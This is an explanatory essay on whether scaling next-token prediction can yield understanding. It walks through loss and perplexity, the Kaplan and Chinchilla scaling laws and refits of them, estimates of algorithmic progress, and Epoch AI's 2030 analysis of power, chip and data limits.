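# Can scaling next-token prediction reach understanding? The evidence on slowing gains since 2024

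## The question and the terms needed to follow it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Its makers first train it to predict the next piece of a text from everything before it. For years, they could reduce the prediction error by using more computing power and more data, and researchers could forecast the size of the reduction fairly well before a training run.

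It is an open question whether scaling next-token prediction can reach understanding. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of the other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. If he is right, any limit on what prediction can achieve would also limit much of the field.

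In late 2024 many people reported that the gains from scaling were flattening, and some concluded that prediction could never lead to understanding. Others thought this was plainly wrong and pointed to what the newest systems could do. Often one side was talking about prediction error and the other about the tasks a finished system could complete. Outsiders also had little data to check either side's claims. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, remarks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that labs rarely share their figures for prediction error.

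### Next-token prediction

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed list. Common words usually get their own token, while rare ones are split into several. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a tokenizer with a list of 201,088 tokens.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), uses the example sentence "I really like chocolate". If each word is one token, a model given "I really like" produces a probability for every token on the list. "Chocolate" might get 0.05, "this" rather more, and "seventeen" almost nothing. The training program looks up the probability of the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, so that this probability would be slightly higher next time. The sentence provides three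 such predictions: "really" from "I", "like" from "I really", and "chocolate" from "I really like".

The text already contains the correct next token, so nobody has to label the data and a developer can train on trillions of tokens. The trained model generates text by repeating the same prediction step. Software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

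### Loss, or log-perplexity

The usual measure of prediction error is the loss, also called log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. For each token in a test text, take the probability that the model gave to the correct token, take the natural logarithm, and change the sign. Then average over all the tokens:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave the first correct token, p₂ is the probability it gave the second, and N is the number of tokens predicted. A lower loss is better. The loss would be 0 for a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1, and about 12.2 for one that spread its probability evenly over 201,088 tokens.

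If the three correct tokens in the chocolate sentence got probabilities of 0.02, 0.20 and 0.05, their negative logarithms would be 3.91, 1.61 and 3.00, and the loss would be the average, 2.84. Raising e (about 2.718) to minus the loss turns it back into a probability, here 0.058. This is the typical probability of a correct token, measured as a geometric mean, so three tokens at 0.058 each would make the sentence as likely as the three original probabilities do.

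Real models do far better than this on computer code, which is more repetitive than ordinary prose. Log-perplexities of 0.91 and 0.76 are realistic for code, and they correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.40 and 0.47 for the correct token. Because the probabilities multiply across tokens, the model with the lower log-perplexity gives the actual text of a 1,000-token passage a probability about 10⁶⁵ times higher.

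Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a loss of 0.91 gives a perplexity of about 2.5, and a loss of 0.76 gives about 2.1. A perplexity of 2.5 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

Loss can also be read as a measure of storage. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved that a good code can store a token of probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so likely tokens take little space and surprising ones take a lot. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to about 1.3 bits per token and 0.76 to about 1.1, whereas a code that treated all 201,088 tokens as equally likely would need 17.6. This is why Pachocki treats a predictor and a compressor as the same thing.

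Three properties of loss matter for reading any claim about it.

Loss is an average over tokens, so a few hard ones can dominate it. A model that assigns a probability of 0.99 to the correct token nine times out of ten, and 0.0001 the other time, has a loss of 0.93. A model that assigns 0.40 every time has almost the same loss, though the two would behave very differently.

The test text has to be held out, meaning that the model did not train on it, because otherwise a low loss may reflect memorised passages. It also has to be the same for every model compared. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a study for the evaluation group METR, examines figures from OpenAI, which tested each of its models on one fixed held-out set drawn from its own codebase. The figures therefore describe prediction of one company's code, and prediction of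 novels or medical records could change differently.

Finally, loss per token depends on the tokenizer. Suppose two models give a 1,000-character passage the same total probability, whose negative logarithm is 200. If one tokenizer cuts the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the losses are 0.80 and 1.00, although neither model predicts better. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives 0.20 for both. Comparing two companies' published losses without correcting for tokenizers is nearly useless. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* makes this correction before comparing models.

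### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining, the first stage in building a model, consists mainly of next-token prediction on a very large body of text. It produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. This makes it awkward to use. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data.

Post-training is everything developers do to the base model afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training program makes the successful attempts more likely. For mathematics and programming, the grader can be an ordinary program that checks the answer or runs the code, so the model can practise on a huge number of problems without a human marking its answers.

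Today's leading models go through both stages. MAI-Thinking-1, a model for step-by-step reasoning, is typical. Microsoft AI (2026) pretrained it from scratch and then ran reinforcement learning for many thousands of steps.

Accounts differ slightly on what pretraining and post-training each contribute. Raschka writes that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness (the software around the model that gives it tools and files) lets it apply the knowledge. Kaplan describes reinforcement learning as teaching models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful assistants, which sounds like more than unlocking what was already there. On either account, the usual loss figures describe only the base model, so post-training cannot change them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*,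 therefore objects that loss leaves out "at least half the picture".

### Four claims that people run together

"Scaling has hit a wall" can mean at least four things:

- Loss falls less than it used to for each unit of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training.
- Loss falls less per year.
- Ability grows less per year.
- Prediction can never yield understanding.

People infer each of these from the one before, and each inference can be wrong. For example, a hypothetical lab might pretrain a new base model each year and measure its loss on the same held-out text. It might then post-train the model and count how many of a fixed set of programming tasks the post-trained version can solve.

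| Year | Pretraining compute (units) | Loss of base model | Tasks solved after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 25% |
| 2 | 12 | 0.88 | 32% |
| 3 | 14 | 0.87 | 55% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.86 | 58% |

In year 1 the lab adds one unit of compute and the loss falls by 0.05. In year 2 it adds ten units and the loss falls by 0.07, or 0.007 per added unit. The return per unit has dropped to about a seventh, but the loss fell further in year 2 because the lab added ten times as much compute. The standard scaling formulas predict diminishing returns of this sort, and progress over time can still be steady or even speed up as long as somebody keeps paying for more compute. A better training method could have the same effect with no extra compute.

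A chart of loss against date shows progress over time, but not how loss changes with training compute. Raschka, looking at OpenAI's chart of loss by date, wrote that he would still love to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis.

In year 3 the lab puts most of its effort into reinforcement learning. The share of tasks solved rises by 23 percentage points, compared with 7 the year before, while loss falls by only 0.01, compared with 0.07. Anyone who tracked only the loss would report a stall. The reverse can also happen if a lab improves its base model but does the post-training badly.

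A model's loss can be a poor guide to its ability even without a second stage of training. Ivanov gives the deliberately unrealistic example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives probability zero to some correct tokens, so its loss is infinite, but it could still have any level of ability. The example shows that loss measures prediction, and that its link with ability has to be established with evidence.

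Ability also has to be measured, and the choice of measure affects the answer. The research organisation Epoch AI used four metrics to look for a change in the pace of progress. One came from WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and allows no external tools. This leaves little room for a model that works best through many rounds of trial and error. If scores on this test grew less this year, anyone who concludes that ability grew less has to explain why the test represents ability in general.

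In year 4 the invented lab gains only 3 points because it has run out of good practice problems for reinforcement learning. This sharp slowdown does not by itself show what prediction can ever achieve, since the year-4 base model might already meet whatever standard of understanding one sets. Shrinking gains also don't show that a ceiling is near. On a score with no upper limit, yearly gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually add up to more than any given number, while gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never total more than 1. With a few noisy data points, it would be hard to tell which kind of series the gains followed. Rapid growth would not prove that prediction can reach understanding either, since someone can hold that a system solves every task on the list and understands none of them.

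Some writers use "understanding" to mean reliable success on unfamiliar problems, some to mean an internal model of the things a text describes, and some to mean a conscious grasp of meaning. A system could have one of these and lack another, so readers cannot judge the claim that prediction never yields understanding without knowing which of the three is meant.

"Prediction" is also ambiguous. It can mean pretraining alone, or it can cover any system that produces its output one token at a time. Today's finished models have also been through reinforcement learning, so their achievements do not refute a claim about pretraining alone. They do count as evidence under the broader meaning, which makes the claim much bolder.

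## How scaling laws work and why each gain costs more

The invented lab's diminishing returns follow from scaling laws, which are formulas that give a model's loss from its size, the amount of its training data or its training compute. Researchers train many smaller models, fit a formula to their losses, and use it to forecast a large run that they can afford to do only once. The best-known formula is

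L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The other five letters are constants that researchers estimate from measured losses.

A/N^α is the penalty for using a model of limited size. A sets how large the penalty is, and the exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows. If α is 0.34, a model with ten times as many parameters has 46% of the penalty, and one with a hundred times as many has 21%. B/D^β works the same way for limited data, and neither penalty ever reaches zero.

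E is the irreducible loss, the value that L approaches as the model and the data grow without limit. It exists because text is partly unpredictable. For a record of fair coin tosses, the best possible predictor gives each result a probability of 0.5, so its loss can't go below ln 2, or about 0.69. In ordinary prose, the second half of a common phrase is nearly certain, while the digits of a stranger's phone number are close to random. E is meant to be the average of this uncertainty over all tokens.

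Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, roughly two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments. Total training compute is therefore about C = 6ND, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers). With a fixed C, a developer can train a larger model only on fewer tokens, and can use the scaling law to find the best balance between model size and number of tokens.

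### How researchers fitted the laws

The approach became standard after Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss follows a power law in model size, dataset size and compute. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Details such as the network's depth or width had little effect within a wide range.

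Larger models also learned more from each token. The team concluded that a lab should train very large models on a relatively modest amount of data and stop well before the loss levels off. Given ten times the compute, a lab following this advice would make its model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Many labs did something like this. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

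Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that these models were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. They trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and used three methods to estimate how best to split a compute budget between model size and data. In the first, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and picked the best run at each level of compute. In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each, which gave a valley-shaped loss curve with the best size at the bottom. In the third, they fitted the formula above to all the final losses. All three methods indicated that model size and data should grow in roughly equal proportion.

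Two differences in the experiments may explain why the 2020 advice was so different. Training programs usually follow a schedule that makes adjustments smaller as a run goes on, and Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, whatever its length. The loss measured partway through a long schedule is higher than a shorter run would reach with a schedule matched to its length. Hoffmann and colleagues think this skewed the comparison. Most of the earlier models were also much smaller, many with fewer than 100 million parameters.

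DeepMind tested the new advice by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. The formula became known as the Chinchilla scaling law.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, though developers often break it on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio is best only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. Small models are cheaper to run, so a company with many users may train one for far longer than the rule suggests, even though a larger model would reach a somewhat lower loss for the same training budget.

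### A worked example

With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated, the law is

L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

For Chinchilla, N is 70 billion and N^0.3392 is about 4,772, so the size penalty is 406.4/4,772, or 0.0852. D is 1.4 trillion and D^0.2849 is about 2,887, so the data penalty is 410.7/2,887, or 0.1423. Adding both penalties to E gives a loss of about 1.921. The training compute is 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

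If a lab has ten times as much compute and increases parameters and tokens in equal proportion, it multiplies each by the square root of ten, about 3.16. With a hundred times the compute, it multiplies each by ten.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0852 | 0.1423 | 1.9208 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.0576 | 0.1025 | 1.8535 |
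| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.0390 | 0.0738 | 1.8062 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.067 and the second by 0.047. The second increase takes ten times as many extra operations as the first, so each extra operation lowers the loss by about one-fourteenth as much on average.

Without E, the two penalties add up to 0.227 at the start, and a hundred times the compute cuts them to 0.113, almost exactly half. Another hundredfold increase would halve them again, to 0.056. Each halving takes about a hundred times as much compute as the one before, and this ratio is the same along the whole curve, so there is no point where scaling goes from working well to not working.

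A lab whose loss fell by 0.067 and then by 0.047 would therefore be getting the results the law predicts. It would have evidence that the law had failed if, for example, it trained the 700-billion-parameter model in the last row with the same method and kind of data, and measured a loss of 1.83 instead of 1.806. A chart of loss against compute on ordinary axes always flattens, whether or not the law holds. If one subtracts E from the loss and puts both axes on a logarithmic scale, the law predicts a nearly straight line, and a slowdown beyond what the law predicts would show up as a bend.

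Hoffmann and colleagues did find that, at high budgets, the best model size grew a little more slowly than a straight line would predict, and they warned that they might still be overestimating how large models should be. That affects how to split a budget more than whether extra compute helps.

Small falls in loss per token, like those in the table, add up over a passage. A fall of 0.067 per token makes a 1,000-token passage about 10²⁹ times more probable. This doesn't show whether the model becomes noticeably more able, or whether anyone can find 14 trillion tokens of good text or the electricity for ever larger runs.

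### How well anyone knows the irreducible loss

If E is 1.6934, a model with a loss of 1.8062 still has 0.113 of avoidable loss left. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat the fit for Epoch AI and found that this estimate of how much prediction can still improve is much less reliable than its precision suggests.

They did not have the original data, so they recovered it from a chart in the 2022 paper that showed each training run as a dot coloured by its loss. They read the position and colour of each dot from the image file, which gave them 245 runs with the loss accurate to within about 0.01. They left out five runs that had very little data for their model size and fitted the formula badly, then fitted the same formula to the other 240.

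| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Refit (standard error) | Refit including the five outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.04) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 (125) | 463 (145) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) | 12,530 (61,650) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.05) |

The constants for model size barely changed, but those for data changed a lot, and E, the supposed floor on the loss, rose by 0.124. That correction is larger than the gain from the hundredfold increase in compute in the worked example, which lowers the loss by 0.115.

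The cause was that the program searching for the best constants had stopped too early. It did so because it averaged errors instead of adding them up, and the original team confirmed this. The published paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. Because D is so large, the rounding raises the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The early stop also produced error bars so narrow that justifying them would take about 600,000 training runs, as Besiroglu and colleagues calculated.

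A simple check supports the refit. Under the formula, the best split of a compute budget makes α times the size penalty equal β times the data penalty, because shifting a little compute between model size and data then gains nothing. For Chinchilla, the original constants give 0.029 for model size and 0.041 for data. They therefore imply that a smaller model trained on more data would be better, at about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the 20 that the same team found with its other two methods. The refitted constants give about 0.028 for both. The correction left the practical advice unchanged, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that advice robust.

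Both estimates of the floor, E, are extrapolations, because the colours in the original chart covered only losses from 5.00 down to 2.00 and both values lie below that. Within the measured range, a higher floor with steeply falling penalties gives much the same losses as a lower floor with gently falling ones, and the two differ clearly only beyond it. The refitted law gives a loss of 1.974 for Chinchilla and 1.886 with a hundred times the compute, which leaves only 0.069 of avoidable loss, compared with 0.113 under the original law. Putting back five unusual runs that the refit left out raises E to 1.89, which is above the 1.886 that the refitted law predicts for the larger model.

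The standard error of 0.03 doesn't capture all of the uncertainty, because it assumes that the formula has the right shape. A formula can fit the existing runs well and still predict poorly where the curve ends. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with an alternative on several collections of training runs. On one of these, the Chinchilla formula accounts for 99.5% of the variation in loss, but its errors are about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. When the fit uses only an L-shaped subset of the runs, its errors far outside the fitted range are about six times those of the alternative.

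E also depends on the kind of text and the tokenizer, which is why the earlier figures for code, 0.91 and 0.76, can be far below either estimate. It may also vary with the prediction method, because a predictor that can use a whole book as context has less uncertainty about the next word than one limited to the last paragraph. Neither 1.69 nor 1.82 is therefore a fixed measure of how predictable language is.

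### Better methods shift the whole curve

A scaling law describes how loss changes when a lab keeps its method and uses more compute. Algorithmic progress means improvements in method or data that reach the same result with less compute, which moves the lab to a lower curve. Chinchilla is an example. The original law gives Gopher a loss of about 1.967 and Chinchilla 1.921 on nearly the same compute, mainly because DeepMind divided it differently between parameters and tokens.

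To measure such improvements over a longer period, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected the results of 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. All of them had perplexity scores on standard collections of Wikipedia articles or newspaper text. The team then added time to the scaling law:

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−g(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−h(Y − Y₀))

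Y is the year a model came out, and Y₀ is a reference year. The constants g and h set how fast each penalty shrinks with time alone. In this formula, a better method makes a model perform as if it had more parameters and more data than it does. Multiplying these two larger amounts gives the "effective compute".

Better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given loss about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, a lab that kept its compute fixed would get the benefit of a tenfold increase in a little over two years. But Ho and colleagues found that growth in compute reduced loss more over those eleven years than better methods did.

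In this formula, progress shrinks the two penalties but leaves E unchanged, so no invention can push the loss below that floor. This is an assumption of the equation, and the data could hardly have tested it. Ho and colleagues set E to zero in most versions of their model because they could not estimate it well, and doing so barely changed the halving time.

A later study by Ho and colleagues, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year, halving the compute needed in less than five months. Progress may not have doubled in speed, because the two studies measured different things. The 2024 study measured prediction loss and deliberately left out post-training, while the 2025 study compared models by their benchmark results, which also reflect better post-training.

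### Improvements that only pay off at scale

A deeper problem with a single yearly rate is that it assumes an improvement which saves half the compute in a small run also saves half in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to test this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An analysis based on the 2024 data implied that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and they wanted to identify the inventions behind that gain.

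They first removed one improvement at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, rather than the 21.7 expected from multiplying their separate effects. Even after adding improvements from other people's work, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, which leaves more than 99% of the supposed 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

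To see how the gains changed with size, the researchers trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, and LSTMs, the older kind that was standard before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's loss fell more steeply as compute increased, so its advantage kept growing. But when the researchers reversed several later improvements to the transformer together, the slope hardly changed.

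Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the compute levels of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and the switch to Chinchilla's split of the compute budget contributed a factor of 3.7. These factors multiply, and together they make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the result depends on a very long extrapolation. But the direct measurements already show the gap widening, which is enough to undermine the idea that a single efficiency figure holds at every scale.

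It also makes the yearly rate depend on which method is used as the baseline. Suppose the avoidable loss falls as C^−0.10 with an old method and as C^−0.12 with a new one, where C is compute in units that make the two losses equal at C = 1. To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs C^1.2, which is C^0.2 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the compute behind notable models grew 4.1 times a year. At that pace, the new method's measured advantage would grow by a third every year. After ten years, researchers would report a 17-fold gain in efficiency if they used the old method as the baseline and no gain if they used the new one, even though nobody had invented anything in that time.

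*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that researchers rarely observe algorithmic progress directly. They estimate it as the growth in capability that growth in compute doesn't explain, much as economists estimate productivity from the growth that labour and capital don't explain. If compute makes the better methods more valuable, this remainder includes some of the effect of compute. Compute and methods also improved over the same years, so it is hard for any statistical fit to separate their effects. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill (2025) that correcting for such a bias might cut the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

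How much this distorts an estimate depends on how long the comparison runs. Davidson (2026) gives an example with made-up numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model, so it reports a gain of about 3.3 times. To remove the effect of scale, it should run the 2026 methods at the old budget of 10²⁵. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that result, the gain is 2.5 times.

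The correction in this example is modest because compute only tripled between the two models. It could be enormous over a decade in which compute grew by a factor of many thousands, so it seems reasonable to trust a recent year-on-year estimate from inside a company more than a figure like 22,000 for a whole era. But companies seldom publish the experiments outsiders would need to make the correction.

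### What Anthropic disclosed about compute

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan of Anthropic said he thought algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. He also disclosed that Anthropic had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of training compute had typically been too high.

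The figure covers post-training as well as pretraining, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. But it applies only to "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply that Anthropic's largest could still have used more compute. In early 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025). Those later models may well have been much bigger and still used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

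A rough calculation can test whether Kaplan's claim is plausible. A budget of 10²⁶ FLOP is about 170 times Chinchilla's. The original Chinchilla law predicts only that this increase would lower the loss from 1.92 to about 1.80. Over the four and a half years since Chinchilla, better methods would be equivalent to multiplying compute by another 110 or so at the 2024 study's halving time of eight months, or by about 3,200 at the 2025 study's sixfold yearly gain.

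So at the slower rate, methods and compute would have contributed about equally, and methods would dominate only at something nearer the faster rate. The comparison is crude, because it sets one company's model against another's and because 170 is an upper limit for most of the Claude models. Still, it suggests why Kaplan's statement can be true even though Ho and colleagues found that compute had mattered more up to 2023. Kaplan was talking about capabilities, which reinforcement learning can raise, while Ho and colleagues were measuring loss, and the two claims cover different years.

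Compute still matters, because researchers find better methods by trying them, and most trials need computers. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. In this model, if a company doubles its compute for experiments and keeps the same staff, progress speeds up by about 37%. The exponents are an assumption, but it seems hard to dispute that more compute for experiments speeds up progress. A company could hold its final training runs below 10²⁶ FLOP, use far more compute for experiments, and show the result as "algorithmic progress".

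### What "scale alone" can mean

In the strict sense, scale alone means adding parameters and tokens while keeping the architecture, training procedure and kind of data the same. The scaling law describes this case. Each halving of the avoidable loss takes about a hundred times more compute, and the loss never goes below E. Scale alone may well be insufficient in this sense, but leading labs change their methods with almost every model.

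Some improvements save more compute at larger scales, so the credit for a gain can't be divided uniquely between scale and method. Another of Davidson's made-up examples concerns a design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token. Suppose it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. A lab that adopts the design and raises its compute 100,000-fold, from 10²⁰ to 10²⁵ FLOP, ends up with 400,000 times the effective compute. The design contributed a factor of 1.1 if it is counted first and a factor of 4 if scaling is counted first, with scaling contributing the rest in each case, and both calculations are correct.

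Charts of loss by date have the same ambiguity. Cotra and Denain calculated that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. On a fixed Chinchilla curve, that would require an enormous jump in compute, but a shift to a better curve could achieve it with much less.

Testing whether scale has stopped working would require holding the method fixed, training models at several levels of compute, and checking whether the largest did worse than the trend from the smaller ones. A bad result would be evidence only against that method, since the next one might follow a different curve. Low compute figures like Anthropic's don't show that prediction has become unimportant, because many of the improvements in these studies are better ways of doing next-token prediction. Prediction could keep improving even if adding compute to a fixed method stopped helping.

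## What Epoch AI's 2024 analyses showed about the limits of scaling

Training with more compute requires more chips and electricity, and usually more text, and any of these could run short. Apart from a refit of the Chinchilla law and a study of how predictable benchmark scores are, Epoch AI's 2024 work mostly examined how much compute and data a developer could obtain. Most of it therefore didn't test whether next-token prediction is near its limits, though people often cite it as evidence of that.

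The main publication was *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, from August 2024. Epoch AI observed that training compute was growing about fourfold a year and that the largest runs had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Six more years of that growth would lead to runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. For each of four constraints that might prevent this, the researchers estimated what would be available to a single developer by 2030 and the largest training run it would allow.

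| Constraint | Estimate for 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | runs of up to nine months | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

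The H100 is an Nvidia chip that was the standard for AI training in 2024, and Epoch uses it as a unit for counting other chips.

### Power and chips

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. With cooling and other equipment, each chip needed about 1,700 watts, so the whole run needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large, but Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. All the data centres in the United States combined drew an average of about 20 gigawatts at the time.

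Under Epoch's estimates, one developer could get 6 gigawatts for a single training run by 2030. Epoch estimated that US data centres could draw about 40 gigawatts at full capacity, and that this might grow to 90 by 2030. Uses other than AI would take about 60 of the 90. If the largest company had a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and used 80% of its share for one training run, that run would have about 8. Each of these steps is uncertain, so the range is 2 to 45 gigawatts.

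A single site would struggle to supply that much power, so the developer would probably have to split the run among several. This seems feasible because the sites only need to exchange results once per batch, the group of tokens that a model processes before the training program adjusts its parameters. The power supply would cost only about 40% as much as the chips. Delays could matter more than cost, since new transmission lines in the US typically take about ten years to complete.

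A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents. If one lab could buy a fifth of the world's output, manufacturers would have to produce about 100 million. Analysts expected Nvidia to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. The shortages were in high-bandwidth memory and in advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor. Silicon wafers were less of a problem, since the H100s expected in 2024 would use only about 5% of the capacity of the relevant production line at TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips.

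Epoch projected that chip output would grow 30% to 100% a year. It allowed for chips that would go to competing labs or serve users, and its central estimate was that one developer could have 100 million H100 equivalents for training, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

### Data and latency

The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens. Epoch estimated that the indexed web, the part that search engines cover, held about 500 trillion tokens of text, or about 30 times as much. The Chinchilla rule increases model size in proportion to training data, so compute could grow about 900-fold, to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video raise the estimate, but nobody knows by how much. Because compute grows with the square of the number of tokens, a 50-fold range in the data estimate means a range of a few thousandfold in compute. Epoch called data the most uncertain of the four constraints.

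Latency is the delay while one step of a computation waits for the previous one. Training runs each batch through the model layer by layer and has to finish one batch before starting the next. Extra chips can speed this up only to a point. Epoch estimated a minimum of about 110 microseconds per layer per batch within a single server.

A model with 1,000 layers would need at least 0.11 seconds per batch, so it could process at most about 215 million batches in nine months. With 60 million tokens in each batch, a rumoured figure for GPT-4, it could train on 1.3 × 10¹⁶ tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that training run would use about 5 × 10³¹ FLOP. Delays between servers lower this limit and larger batches raise it, but it stays far above what power and chips would allow.

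### What the 2030 estimate does and does not test

Epoch concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP were likely feasible by 2030, and that power would limit scaling first, followed by chips. "Likely" is about right, since the low ends of the ranges for power, chips and data all fall below that figure. Epoch left mostly open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars needed.

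A run of that size would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, which used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. The Chinchilla scaling law, with its original constants, predicts that this increase would lower the loss from about 1.83 to 1.73. It doesn't predict what a model with that loss could do, or whether it would understand anything.

These are all limits on inputs. An electricity shortage could stop labs from building larger models, but it wouldn't show whether those models would have understood more, and neither would a plentiful supply. Epoch expected larger models to be more capable because earlier ones had been, but its calculations about power stations and chip factories don't test that expectation. So the 2024 report is weak evidence for any claim about what prediction can achieve. It is also awkward to cite as evidence that scaling has hit a wall, because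 its main finding was that scaling could probably continue for six years.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025) distinguished several meanings of "hitting a wall". It found little public evidence that the scaling laws for next-token prediction were breaking down, but a convincing case that further scaling was getting harder because of the money, data, power and chips required.

### How much human text there is

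A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter would need about 800 trillion tokens, more than Epoch estimated the indexed web contained. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) gives the estimate of the web's size.

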